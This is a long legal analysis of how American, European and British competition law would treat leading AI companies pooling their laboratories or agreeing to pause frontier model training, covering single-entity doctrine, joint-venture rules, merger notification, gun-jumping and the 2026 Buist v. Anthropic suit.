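Courts have split on stakes near 80%. Federal trial courts in northern California and New York held that a parent with 80% could not conspire with its subsidiary, and one in Illinois held the same at 82.3%. A court in Oregon refused to protect a parent with 75%. An appeals court had earlier allowed a claim against a parent with 79% of the equity, even though the parent held all the voting stock. Meyers says that decision drew wide criticism. A Georgia court protected a parent with only 51%, although a single investment group held the remaining 49%.

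Those cases concerned whether a parent could conspire with its own subsidiary. In an AI pool, a plaintiff would also ask whether the two owners had conspired with each other, which depends on whether the larger one needed the smaller one's consent. If the larger owner could order the pause alone, the decision was its own. But a company that had handed over its models might well have demanded a veto over stopping work on them, and each owner would then have to decide to pause. Similarly, where a company's articles require a supermajority for fundamental matters, Meyers would protect a parent only if it held enough votes to decide those matters by itself.

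The incentives also favour this design. In the illustration, an 80% owner bears $7.2 billion of the pool's loss, so it would profit from the pause only if it gained more than that outside the pool. A 20% owner bears only $1.8 billion. If the minority owner has no veto and no right to train alone, courts that focus on control would probably treat the pool's pause as unilateral. Courts that require nearly full ownership might disagree, particularly because the minority owner is a former competitor rather than a passive investor.

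### Exit rights and temporary pools

A right to leave weakens the single-entity claim because an owner that can leave and train alone is still a potential competitor. Stevens relied on the football teams' freedom to license their own trademarks "at any point". Werden finds this hard to reconcile with the teams' own documents. Most of the teams had put their trademark rights into a trust in 1982, the trust had given NFL Properties an exclusive licence, and three quarters of the participating teams had to agree before anyone could amend or dissolve the trust. If Werden is right, making it difficult for one owner to leave may not secure single-entity treatment while the owners can together undo the arrangement.

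That cannot be the whole test, since the owners of almost any joint company can agree to dissolve it. The assets and staff they would take with them should matter more. A departing owner could resume training almost immediately if the companies had only licensed their models and lent their staff to the pool, but would receive money and have to start again if they had sold everything to the pool for shares. The claim is stronger if the pool owns its assets outright and no owner has a right to take them back.

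A pool that dissolves after two years would have a much weaker claim to be a single entity. Each owner would expect to compete with the others again soon, so it would have reason to consider how a pause would affect its position afterwards. The enforcement agencies' 2000 guidelines offer a rough standard for permanence. The agencies ordinarily treated a venture as a merger only if it ended all competition among its members in the relevant market and would not expire within a limited period, generally ten years. According to Felstead, the guidelines were the agencies' joint position only until 2024, but a court could still find the reasoning persuasive.

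A short-lived joint venture can keep some antitrust protection, as Equilon shows. Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court Clarifies Antitrust Rules Governing Joint Ventures* (2006) notes that the rule of reason applied to Equilon's prices even though its owners had an option to unravel it after a fixed term. But that protection does not make the owners a single entity. Equilon also refined and sold petrol throughout its existence, and its founders expected it and its eastern counterpart to save up to $800 million a year. A two-year pool that was paused for most of its life would have little comparable activity, and a court might regard it as a pause agreement in corporate form.

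To strengthen their claim, the owners could make the pool permanent, transfer their assets for good and give up any right to train alone. A permanent pool would also prevent an owner from resuming training when the pause became expensive. But the same terms make the pool harder to form lawfully. The Justice Department said in its brief that a joint venture may be lawful where a merger of the same companies would not be, because it preserves some competition among its owners. The owners of a two-year pool with generous exit rights could rely on that point in merger review, but owners who contributed everything permanently would have to justify ending all competition among themselves in frontier AI.

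## If the pooled laboratory is not a single entity

If the pooled developer fails the single-entity test, its owners lose the argument that Section 1 does not apply, but a plaintiff must still prove that their pause restrains trade unreasonably. How hard this is to prove depends mainly on the standard the court uses. Genuine joint research makes the court more likely to use the rule of reason, which is the more lenient standard.

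### Joint research and the choice of standard

Courts reserve the per se rule for agreements that do little except limit competition. Two Supreme Court cases about joint prices show the difference that integration makes. In *Arizona v. Maricopa County Medical Society* (1982), doctors agreed on the maximum fees they would charge insured patients. They practised separately, pooled no capital and shared no losses, and the Court condemned the agreement per se even though it capped prices. In *Broadcast Music v. CBS* (1979), composers let two organisations sell licences that covered all their songs for one fee. The fee was also a joint price, but the Court applied the rule of reason because it treated the licence as a new product that no composer could have offered alone.

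The contract pool resembles the doctors' agreement. A shared laboratory that actually trains models is closer to the music licence, since its owners may jointly fund a training run that none of them would fund alone. A court would therefore probably apply the rule of reason to a pause of the laboratory's own training, by analogy with *Texaco v. Dagher*, which held that a working joint venture's pricing was not per se illegal.

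The owners' other promises need separate treatment. A promise not to train frontier models elsewhere could avoid the per se rule if the joint research reasonably required it, for example to stop an owner from taking shared methods to a private project. A promise to hold back products that the owners had built without the laboratory would add nothing to the research, so a court could condemn it per se and still judge the rest of the venture under the rule of reason. If the companies founded the laboratory in May and paused it in June, before it had trained anything, a judge might well decide that the research was a pretext.

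The Supreme Court described the rule of reason in *NCAA v. Alston* (2021) as a three-step inquiry. The plaintiff must first prove substantial harm to competition. The defendants must then show that the restraint also benefits competition. If they do, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive arrangement would achieve the same benefit.

The harm from a pause depends largely on which developers are outside the pooled laboratory. If two minor developers stopped training, their customers could switch to better models from other companies. Customers would have few alternatives if OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all stopped together, so a pause becomes harder to defend as it becomes more effective.

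The owners would find it hard to show a benefit to competition, because the benefits of joint research come from training models, which a pause suspends. They could argue that the pause improves the eventual product. Businesses might buy more from a developer whose models they trusted, and a serious accident could destroy demand for everyone's models. Courts can weigh such benefits, but the owners would need evidence for them.

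### Buist v. Anthropic

The first lawsuit over a coordinated slowdown concerns companies that have pooled nothing. On 18 September 2026, four AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in the federal trial court for the Northern District of California. Their only claim in *Buist v. Anthropic, PBC*, brought under Section 1, is that the four competitors agreed to slow the improvement of their models. The plaintiffs are in Florida and California and want to represent paying subscribers across the country, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*.

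The alleged agreement formed in public, mostly on 12 September, the day Amodei published his first essay. *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026) gives the plaintiffs' account. Musk shared the essay within about an hour, with the words "Dario is right". Altman wrote that he agreed on the need to pace the frontier and committed OpenAI to the first step of the plan. Hassabis called the essay the right path forward. Two days later, Altman said that AI progress "should be slower than it otherwise could be".

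The plaintiffs also cite the July statement in which senior laboratory staff acknowledged intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and they allege that a working group of company representatives has met regularly since then. On 15 September OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. But Stan notes that the plaintiffs have no internal documents, confidential witnesses or meeting minutes. They also do not allege that the companies' safety concerns are fake.

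The plaintiffs' argument about intent relies on the remarks about a waiver. They treat Amodei's call for one as proof that the companies understood the legal risk, and Altman's refusal to wait for one as proof that the companies went ahead anyway. The inference is weaker than it seems, since a company may ask for permission because it has not yet made the agreement it wants to make.

It is also unclear whether the public statements amount to an agreement. Colluding openly does not protect competitors, but under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) a complaint must allege facts that suggest an agreement, not just similar behaviour. Musk endorsed an essay without promising to slow anything. The step Altman accepted, admitting outside evaluators, does not by itself limit anyone's output. Lehane's remark and the working group could be more damaging because they point to private discussions whose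 content the plaintiffs could demand if the case proceeds.

The subscribers' alleged loss is also unusual because nobody raised the price of a subscription. The plaintiffs say they pay for a stream of improvements as well as today's model, so a slower stream at the same price is an overcharge. They concede that the effect has not yet appeared in the products, because development takes months, but argue that the agreement has already changed the companies' incentives to invest. They seek triple damages and an injunction against the alleged agreement.

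The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down alone. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their view that antitrust law forbids the "shortcut" of replacing individual accountability with collective restraint. They also accept that the companies may ask Congress or the White House for regulation or an exemption. This concedes little, because the Supreme Court has held since *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961) that competitors may lobby together for a law, even one that would restrain trade.

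By 3 October 2026, all four companies had received the complaint and none had responded. The court had not certified a class, and the plaintiffs had proved none of their allegations. The companies' responses were due on 14 and 15 October, and Magistrate Judge Nathanael Cousins is to hold the first case conference on 23 December.

A plaintiff suing the owners of a shared laboratory could point to the founding contracts as the agreement, but would probably have to prove actual harm to competition under the rule of reason. The *Buist* plaintiffs, by contrast, must struggle to prove an agreement, but if they succeed, they can ask the court to condemn it as illegal per se.

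### Professional Engineers and the safety defence

Defendants in either case would want to argue that racing to build more capable AI is dangerous. The main obstacle is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's ethics code forbade members to discuss fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer, so clients could not compare prices. The society argued that engineers competing on price would cut corners and endanger the public with badly designed structures.

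Justice Stevens, writing for the Supreme Court, called this argument a "frontal assault" on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Congress had decided that competition produces better goods and services as well as lower prices. Judges applying the rule of reason may therefore ask whether an agreement helps or harms competition, but not whether competition is desirable. Stevens wrote that an exception for dangerous products would be "tantamount to a repeal of the statute", since cars, medicines, food and aircraft parts can all injure people if defective.

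Felstead gives the best argument for treating AI differently. The danger is catastrophic and diffuse, and it would fall largely on people outside any transaction. Competition improves a product when customers notice its faults and go elsewhere. A customer choosing between two AI models has no comparable reason to pay extra to protect strangers, so competition may supply too little of that protection.

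This is sound economics, but it doesn't distinguish AI from engineering as clearly as its supporters need. A collapsing bridge also kills people who never hired the engineer, and the society had expressly invoked public safety. The remaining difference is scale, which a judge might find decisive if the evidence of catastrophic danger were strong. But *Professional Engineers* suggests that protection should come from Congress or a regulator, and in *Alston* the Supreme Court repeated that courts may not ask whether competition is good or bad.

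Some courts have been more flexible. In *United States v. Brown University* (1993), which concerned an agreement among elite universities to offer financial aid only according to need, a federal appeals court told the trial judge to give more weight to the universities' claim that the agreement helped poorer students attend. But the universities could also present this as a benefit to competition, because the students were customers and the agreement arguably gave them more choice. AI companies might similarly argue that safety is a quality their own customers value, but it would be harder to present protecting everyone else as a benefit to competition.

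A narrowly designed pause could also help the defendants. The engineers' ban applied to simple and complex projects alike. A pause that began only when a model failed a defined test, and ended once its developer had fixed the fault, would restrict much less. Anthropic has said that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. Those terms may help a plaintiff prove an agreement, but under the rule of reason they would also help the defendants rebut the claim that a less restrictive arrangement would have been enough.

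### The research venture statute

Congress lowered the antitrust risk of joint research through the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. It passed the original version in 1984, when it feared that antitrust law was discouraging American companies from sharing research, and extended it to joint production in 1993. The Act guarantees that courts will judge a qualifying venture under the rule of reason, and it can reduce the damages, but it does not exempt anyone from Section 1.

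The companies can limit damages by notifying the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) within 90 days of signing their written agreement. In the notification, they name the parties and describe the venture's nature and objectives, and the government publishes a notice. The agencies do not approve the venture and can still sue to stop it. But private plaintiffs and states that sue over conduct described in the notification can recover only their actual losses, with interest and legal costs, instead of three times those losses.

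The difference could be large. Suppose that ten million subscribers each paid $20 a month during a six-month pause, and that a jury found the pause made the service worth 5% less. The subscribers' combined loss would be $60 million. The companies would owe $180 million under the ordinary rule, but $60 million plus interest under the Act.

A laboratory that trained and tested models for its owners would fit the Act's definition of a joint venture, which covers experiments, the development and testing of prototypes, and the exchange of research information. If it also produced the models that its owners put into their products, the limit on damages would apply only if its main production facilities were in the United States. Each party, and whoever controls it, would also have to be American or come from a country whose antitrust law treats American companies as well as its own.

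The Act is much less useful for a pause, because Congress excluded several kinds of agreement that a pause might need:

- restrictions on the parties' other research and development, unless these are reasonably required to protect shared secrets or results from misuse;
- restrictions on what the parties produce outside the venture;
- most restrictions on how the parties market or distribute their products;
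- division of markets among competitors.

An excluded agreement is not automatically illegal, but the companies lose the Act's protection for it and face the ordinary rules. The owners could reasonably argue that postponing the laboratory's own training run to allow more safety tests is part of carrying out joint research, though the pause would fit within the Act more easily if the laboratory kept testing throughout. A ban on training elsewhere would normally fall outside the Act, except where it prevented an owner from misusing shared code or results. Companies that merely promised one another to halt their separate research could not rely on the Act, because such a promise is not a joint research venture.

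### Asking the agencies in advance

Companies can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the Department currently intends to challenge what they propose to do. The procedure covers only future conduct. According to the legal scholar Madhavi Singh, its most frequent subjects are joint ventures and exchanges of business information. The Department can move quickly. During the COVID-19 pandemic, it issued several letters declining to challenge medical suppliers that wanted to speed up the production and distribution of protective equipment and medicines.

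Singh recommends a review for Project Glasswing, a group of more than 40 companies to which Anthropic gave exclusive access to its Claude Mythos model to find and repair security flaws. The project limited access to a model but did not stop anyone from building one. Even so, Singh sees possible violations of Section 1, because the members exchange technical information and their excluded competitors must wait for the same help. A review could confine the exchanges to security risks, limit how long the exclusive access lasts, and check whether the safety reasons are genuine.

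The Department could examine a pooled laboratory in the same way, but its letter would give only partial protection, because the Department could still sue later. More importantly, the letter would not bind private plaintiffs like those in *Buist*, or state attorneys general, who Felstead notes need not follow federal enforcement policy. The medical suppliers also had an easier case because they were cooperating to increase output, while the laboratory's owners would be asking to reduce it.

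General guidance might reach more companies. In February 2026 the Justice Department and the FTC opened a joint public inquiry into new guidance on collaboration among competitors, to replace the guidelines they had withdrawn in 2024. They asked specifically about emerging technologies and data sharing, and several respondents requested protection for AI safety work. Felstead wants the agencies to explain when they would judge a pause under the rule of reason. Companies could learn from such guidance when the government is likely to sue, but courts would not have to follow it, and it could not overrule *Professional Engineers*.

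### The dispute over an exemption

Only Congress can give a pause agreement reliable protection from private lawsuits. The companies' requests have varied in scope. Amodei asked only for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026). That waiver would not protect an agreement to stop training, whereas the broad exemption that Law360 reported would cover the slowdown itself.

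An antitrust exemption has had some support in Congress. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported in September that senators had tried to attach one to defence legislation. Felstead suggested in Lawfare that Congress could add safe harbours for safety work to existing statutes, or copy the exemption for companies that share information about cyber threats. The cyber exemption would be a convenient model for reporting dangerous capabilities, but it covers information sharing, so a law allowing a pause would have to go considerably further.

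The administration's hostility goes beyond the charge of "moat-digging". President Donald Trump has called efforts to limit the technology part of a "conspiracy". The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for safety regulation while seeking permission to agree on limits among themselves, as Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports.

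The two requests are less inconsistent than Ferguson suggests. A company that wants every developer to slow down may prefer a statute and ask for an exemption in case Congress does not pass the statute. Whether the charge of moat-digging is fair depends on what the exemption would allow. If the leading companies stopped only their own training, smaller competitors would have time to catch up. The leading companies could entrench themselves if they were also allowed to set the standards that newcomers must meet, or to decide who gets chips.

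Critics outside the government have made similar accusations. Hanley and Rao's *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (*Washington Monthly*, 2026) calls the request for an exemption "a ruse" and proposes a structure for safety talks in the meantime. The law professor Zephyr Teachout goes further in *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (The Capitol Forum, 2026). She argues that the companies want to detach AI regulation from ordinary law, and groups the request with their calls for a special AI regulator and a federal law overriding state ones.

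The antitrust experts on the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's panel who opposed an exemption gave more practical reasons. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another expected Congress to produce an incoherent law. A third preferred binding regulation of AI, arguing that the major developers have shown they are not driven by the safety of society. At least one panellist was open to an exemption, fearing that explicit coordination without an exemption or guidance would gradually weaken antitrust rules.

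One panellist raised a legal objection to the common view that existing law is flexible enough. Someone would have to weigh lost competition against safety to decide when safety should prevail, and *Professional Engineers* arguably forbids courts and agencies to do so. The objection is strong for an agreement to pause, but matters less for joint testing or a shared warning system, which need not restrict anyone's output. The lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have more room for collective safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

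Felstead also rejects a general exemption. He wants a narrow mechanism for safety cooperation, with conditions that would prevent companies from using it as cover for ordinary collusion. He considers a binding statute the cleanest solution for a pause, though an unlikely one in the near term.

### A federal project

If the federal government ran the laboratory itself, the owners' difficulties with the single-entity test would not arise. In *United States Postal Service v. Flamingo Industries* (2004), a company that made mail sacks lost its contract and accused the Postal Service of trying to create a monopoly in sack production. The Supreme Court unanimously dismissed the antitrust claims. The Sherman Act imposes liability on a "person", and the Court held that the United States is not a person under the Act, and neither is the Postal Service, because it is part of the federal government.

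A federal agency that trained frontier models could therefore pause training without violating Section 1. This protection is broader than a single entity's, because a private firm that counts as one actor must still obey Section 2 and a federal agency need not. It also does not depend on the agency's motive, its market share or how many companies' researchers or chips it had taken over.

The companies would remain "persons". If several of them supplied the project and agreed with one another to stop their private training, Section 1 would apply to that agreement. A jointly owned company could not claim the protection merely because officials had helped set it up or had a seat on its board. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known and approved of their programme to buy up surplus petrol. The Supreme Court replied that informal approval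 conferred no immunity, because Congress had provided a formal procedure that the companies had not used. AI companies that officials brought together to discuss a pause, as Amodei has suggested, would be in much the same position.

Congress can also withdraw the protection. In 2006, two years after *Flamingo*, it made the Postal Service subject to antitrust law for the services it sells in competition with private companies.

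## Forming the entity: the agreement to combine and who reviews it

The single-entity doctrine can protect a combined firm's conduct, but not the agreement that creates the firm. If OpenAI and Google signed a contract to pool their laboratories, they would still be competitors with separate owners when they signed, so the contract would be concerted action. If the contract also committed the combined firm to pause in its second year, that commitment would be an agreement between rivals, even though a single firm would carry it out.

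### The joint venture label

Timken, a bearing manufacturer, had agreements with its British and French affiliates that divided the world into sales territories, fixed prices and kept out competitors. It argued that these agreements were incidental to a joint venture with Dewar, an English businessman who had helped it buy the British company. Justice Hugo Black rejected this defence in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Timken Roller Bearing Co. v. United States* (1951), writing that "perhaps every agreement and combination to restrain trade could be so labeled". Timken also said that tariffs and quotas left it no other practical way to do business abroad. Black answered that only Congress could change the statute so drastically. AI companies that argued a race left them no alternative could expect a similar answer.

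Some of *Timken* is out of date. Black wrote that common ownership or control is no defence, but since *Copperweld* that has been wrong for a parent and its wholly owned subsidiary. *Dagher* has also made courts more lenient towards ventures that really combine their owners' businesses. But a court still looks at what the parties agreed to do, whatever they call it.

The Tucson newspapers in *Citizen Publishing* had even transferred their equipment to a company they owned equally. Each paper named two of the company's five directors, and the Citizen chose the fifth from three candidates the Star proposed. The papers' combined annual profit rose from $27,531 in 1940 to $1,727,217 in 1964. The U.S. Supreme Court still called the Section 1 violations "plain beyond peradventure".

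The newspapers' main defence was that the Citizen had been failing in 1940. The Supreme Court replied that the Citizen's owners had never tried to sell it to anyone else. The Court affirmed the trial court's decree, which allowed some joint operation to continue but required the papers to stop setting prices jointly, pooling profits and promising not to compete. A decree with similar terms would remove most of the features that make a full contribution look like one firm.

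Courts today would probably judge the formation of a working pooled developer much as they judge a merger, but the founding agreement would still have to comply with both Section 1 of the Sherman Act and Section 7 of the Clayton Act.

### A new company can still be an acquisition

The founders of a joint laboratory might argue that they had acquired nothing, because the company did not exist before they created it. Two chemical manufacturers, Pennsalt and Olin, made this argument to the U.S. Supreme Court in *United States v. Penn-Olin Chemical Co.* (1964), after forming Penn-Olin to produce and sell sodium chlorate in the southeastern United States. They said that Section 7 covered only the purchase of a business already operating.

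Justice Tom Clark disagreed. Section 7 depends on an acquisition's effect on competition, and companies that buy shares in a joint venture they are forming stop competing with it and, in its line of business, with each other. "Realistically, the parents would not compete with their progeny," he wrote. This holds even if the parents were only potential competitors, as Pennsalt and Olin were. Pennsalt had supplied 8.9% of the region's sodium chlorate in 1960, with Olin as its sales agent, but Olin had never produced the chemical commercially. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already compete, so Section 7 would cover their joint company more clearly than it covered Penn-Olin.

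The Court found no Section 1 violation on the record before it, but it sent the Section 7 claim back for further findings. Under Section 7, the government need not prove actual harm, only a reasonable likelihood that competition will lessen substantially. The trial court ruled for the companies again, and an equally divided Supreme Court affirmed in *United States v. Penn-Olin Chemical Co.* (1967). The government lost the case, but the Court's earlier ruling in its favor on the reach of Section 7 still stands.

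### Who has to notify

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires companies to report large acquisitions to the Justice Department and the FTC, and to wait before completing them. The lowest reporting threshold, which the FTC adjusts every year, has been $133.9 million since 17 February 2026, according to the FTC's *Revised Jurisdictional Thresholds for Section 7A of the Clayton Act* (2026). The duty to report also depends on the size of the parties, but only for transactions between that figure and $535.5 million. The filing fee for a transaction of $5.869 billion or more is $2.46 million.

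Any leading AI laboratory is worth far more than these amounts, so the duty to notify would depend mainly on the pool's legal form. The rules below come largely from the FTC's *Premerger Notification; Reporting and Waiting Period Requirements* (2005).

| Form of the pool | Who must notify |
|---|---|
| Contract pool, with no transfer of shares or assets | Nobody |
| New corporation | Each founder whose voting shares exceed the threshold |
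| New partnership or limited liability company (LLC) | Only a founder entitled to at least half of the profits, or half of the assets on dissolution |
| New non-profit in the tax categories that the rules list | Nobody |
| Merger under a new holding company | The merging companies |

Suppose three laboratories form a pool worth $300 billion and take equal shares. If the pool is a corporation, each founder receives $100 billion in voting shares and must file. *Corporations or unincorporated entities at time of formation*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, exempts the corporation itself from filing. If the pool is an LLC, nobody has to file, because no founder is entitled to half of its profits or to half of its assets on dissolution. FTC staff (2012) applied the same rule to an LLC with two founders and agreed that the one with 66.7% had to file but the one with 33.3% did not.

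Some commenters asked the FTC to consider who governs an LLC as well as who receives its profits. The FTC declined because LLC governance structures vary too much for such a test to work. An owner with 45% of the profits could therefore appoint every manager and still have no duty to file. Courts applying *American Needle* would give that owner's control great weight, so the notification rules and the single-entity test can treat the same arrangement very differently.

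The LLC route has limits. If a company contributes its laboratory after the LLC has been formed, the LLC may have to report the acquisition. Under Rule 801.90, the agencies also disregard any device that companies use to avoid filing and look at the substance of the deal. Founders who chose an LLC for ordinary tax or management reasons would have a good answer to a charge of avoidance, unless their emails discussed how to escape review. Section 7 still applies to a deal that nobody has to report.

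### Chips, weights and licences

Companies could also build a pool by transferring assets to it one at a time. Buying new chips from a manufacturer in the ordinary course of business is exempt from notification, but taking over a competitor's working cluster, with its staff and models, would be much harder to describe as a routine purchase.

No notification rule deals specifically with model weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. The closest guidance concerns patents. The law firm Foley & Lardner explains that the FTC has historically treated a licence as an acquisition of assets if it excludes even the company granting it in some respect, but not if it is non-exclusive. The FTC (2013) adopted a broader rule for the pharmaceutical industry alone, but Pink Sheet (2012) reported when the agency proposed the rule that exclusive patent transfers in other industries remained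 potentially reportable. By analogy, a laboratory that gave the pool sole use of its weights might have to treat the licence as a transfer of assets, while one that kept the right to use and improve them probably would not.

AI companies have already used the gap. Nvidia took a non-exclusive licence to the technology of Groq, a designer of AI chips, and agreed to hire its key employees. The companies apparently did not file a premerger notification. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Nvidia's chief executive in March 2026 suggesting the deal's structure might violate the anti-avoidance rule, according to HSF Kramer's *When Is a Transaction That Avoids HSR a Transaction for Avoidance* (2026).

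FTC officials share some of that suspicion. Commissioner Mark Meador said in January that the agency can examine such hiring deals even when nobody filed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Talent Acquisitions Can Face FTC Scrutiny Under Merger Laws* (2026). In June, Ferguson told MLex (2026) that such billion-dollar deals make him "a little nervous". He also said the FTC had asked the public whether its reporting requirements cover them.

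Outright transfers would therefore strengthen a pooled developer's claim to be a single entity, but they are also more likely to require notification.

### From the filing to a lawsuit

Companies that file in 2026 use the old HSR form. In February 2025 the FTC introduced a much longer one that required written explanations and more documents, but a federal judge in Texas struck it down a year later. Mondaq's *Denying FTC Request, Fifth Circuit Ends Stay* reports that the judge found the FTC had exceeded its authority and had not shown that the benefits reasonably outweighed the extra cost. Greenfield, Lange and colleagues (2026) report in *What's Old Is New Again* that on 19 March 2026 an appeals court refused to keep the new form in force during the FTC's appeal. Squire Patton Boggs' *HSR Update Fifth Circuit Action Reinstates Prior HSR Rules and Form* confirms that the earlier rules apply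 in the meantime. In July, Goodwin's *Antitrust & Competition Technology 1H 2026 Update* (2026) still described the form's long-term future as unsettled.

Even the old form requires the merging parties to submit documents in which officers or directors assessed the deal's effect on competition. If a laboratory's board had discussed the merger as a way to slow every competitor at once, the agencies could learn this on the day of filing.

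Most deals then wait 30 days. The FTC (2023) explains that the delay lets the agencies go to court before the companies have integrated too far to restore the earlier competition. This concern is especially serious for AI laboratories because a court cannot make researchers forget a competitor's training methods the way it can order a company to sell a factory.

If the agency wants to investigate further, it issues a "second request" for more documents and data. The companies then cannot close the deal until 30 days after they substantially comply, and they often agree to wait longer. In July 2026 the Justice Department introduced a model agreement on timing, according to Law360's *DOJ Looks To Streamline Some Merger Reviews*. It also began to offer a narrower second request, which Law360's *Assessing DOJ Antitrust's New, Faster Merger Review Option* presents as a sign of a friendlier attitude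 to business. A merger of leading AI developers would be a poor candidate for a narrow inquiry because the agency would have to study training, computing, consumer products and sales to businesses together.

At the end of the investigation, the agency can let the deal proceed, negotiate a settlement or sue to stop it. *November HSR reported transactions jump to 260* (Robinson, 2026) reports that the FTC and several states sued on 2 December to block Cintas's $5.5 billion purchase of UniFirst, two months after both companies certified that they had complied with their second requests. Companies reported 2,555 transactions in the fiscal year to September 2026, by a preliminary count, but only a small share of deals reach litigation.

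Law360's *FTC's Ferguson* reports that the FTC now challenges mergers only in federal court, and no longer before its own administrative judge. Settlements usually require the companies to sell a business or accept conditions on their conduct. A condition requiring the merged company to keep releasing better models would prevent the pause that the merger was meant to allow.

Politics may influence which of these outcomes the companies get. A Supreme Court decision has left the FTC as beholden to the White House as the Justice Department is, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Defends Overlapping Antitrust Authorities*. The companies therefore could not count on one agency being more receptive than the other.

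### Pausing while the merger is under review

Merging companies commit gun-jumping if they begin to act as one firm too early. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, a buyer may not take control of the other business before the waiting period ends. Under Section 1, the companies remain separate actors until they close the deal, so they may not coordinate as competitors before then, even if the waiting period has ended.

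The leading recent case concerned a halt in production. In 2021 the oil companies XCL Resources and Verdun Oil agreed to buy a third, EP Energy, for $1.4 billion. According to the government, XCL took control of important parts of EP's business as soon as the companies signed and stopped it from drilling new wells. EP then ran short of oil it had promised to customers. The arrangement lasted about three months. In January 2025 the three companies agreed to pay $5.6 million, a record American penalty for gun-jumping.

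A merger contract that let one laboratory veto another's training runs would work in much the same way. A buyer may normally forbid the target from doing anything unusual before closing, such as selling a major asset. But training larger models is a frontier developer's ordinary business, so a ban on it would resemble XCL's ban on drilling.

A mutual promise to stop training until the merger closed would be no safer. The two laboratories would have agreed as competitors to restrict output, even though neither would control the other. The per se rule might even apply, since protecting the value of a merger rarely requires both sides to stop developing products.

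The Hart-Scott-Rodino penalty alone might not deter the companies. At the 2025 maximum of $53,088 a day, a violation lasting 182 days would cost each company at most about $9.7 million. The private equity firm KKR could pay a proposed $250 million for alleged violations of the filing rules, according to Robinson. Customers could also sue under Section 1 for triple damages, which might far exceed either sum.

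Each laboratory could still pause for its own reasons, but it would have to decide without consulting its merger partner and would be wise to record those reasons. The companies may plan their integration, usually with separate teams handling sensitive information, but they may not carry it out yet. A long review could therefore add a year or more of competition between laboratories that wanted to merge because they thought that competition was dangerous.

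### States, customers and late challenges

State attorneys general and private plaintiffs could challenge the merger even after federal approval. *Chapter I. Background*, part of a practice guide to joint ventures, notes that they can also enforce Section 7. In *California v. American Stores* (1990), California sued over a supermarket merger after the FTC had approved it with conditions. The Supreme Court held that a court could order the merged company to sell the stores it had bought.

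States have become more active in reviewing mergers. Colorado and Washington now require companies to send them copies of certain federal merger filings, and Goodwin reports that other states are considering similar laws. Several states brought and later settled their own case against Paramount Skydance's $110 billion purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery, according to Law360's *Monthly Merger Review Snapshot*. California would be an obvious candidate to examine an AI merger because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters there.

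Private plaintiffs must show that lost competition threatens to injure them. Subscribers could point to higher prices or slower improvement. A rival developer would struggle more, because it would gain customers if the pool paused, though it might complain if the pool cut off its supply of chips. Private suits can succeed even where the government has declined to act. In *Steves & Sons v. JELD-WEN* (2021), a door maker persuaded a federal appeals court to uphold the forced sale of a factory that its supplier had acquired in a merger years earlier. The Justice Department had investigated the merger and did not challenge it.

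The government can still challenge a merger after the waiting period ends. Du Pont bought a large stake in General Motors between 1917 and 1919. The government sued in 1949, and the U.S. Supreme Court found a violation in 1957 (*United States v. du Pont & Co.*). In *Citizen Publishing*, the government sued 25 years after the newspapers signed their agreement. Private plaintiffs have less freedom to wait, because courts may refuse them relief if they delay unreasonably.

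Late challenges matter to a pooled developer because courts measure an acquisition's effects at the time of the lawsuit, as the U.S. Supreme Court said in *Penn-Olin*. The agencies might find a merger harmless when they review it because the laboratories plan to train larger models together. If the merged firm then stopped training for two years, a plaintiff could use the pause as evidence that the merger had reduced competition. Even if the pause were unilateral under Section 1, it might help to undo the merger under Section 7.

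Renewing a temporary pool could create a further risk. Justice John Marshall Harlan, concurring in *Citizen Publishing*, thought the Court should have examined the newspapers' 1953 decision to extend their agreement, made when both had been profitable for years. The majority did not adopt his approach. But if the owners of a two-year AI pool renewed it, a plaintiff could argue that they had made a new agreement and had to justify it on the facts at the time of renewal.

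### Europe, Britain and China

European Union merger law would cover a full merger of companies with large enough sales. It covers a jointly controlled company only if it is a full-function joint venture, meaning it operates on a lasting basis as an independent business, with its own management, staff, money and access to the market. A full contribution would probably qualify. A shared laboratory that worked mainly for its owners probably would not, and the European Commission could then examine it under Article 101, the EU's counterpart to Section 1. A pool designed to last only two years might also fail the test.

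For a full-function venture, the Commission also considers whether owners that remain in related markets would use it to coordinate. The Commission may still review deals below the thresholds, since it encourages member states to refer smaller hiring deals to it, according to Torys (2026). European gun-jumping fines can be much larger than American ones. The Commission fined the telecoms company Altice €124.5 million in 2018, partly for contract terms that gave it a veto over ordinary business decisions at a company it was buying.

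In the United Kingdom, notification is generally voluntary, but the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can open an investigation itself, order the companies to stay separate and prohibit the deal. The CMA's test is whether businesses have ceased to be distinct, and a venture does not have to be full-function to meet it. In 2024 the CMA decided that it could review Microsoft's hiring of most of the AI company Inflection's staff, together with a non-exclusive licence, as a merger, although it cleared the deal. Splitting a pool into licences and job offers would therefore be less likely to avoid review in the United Kingdom than in the United States.

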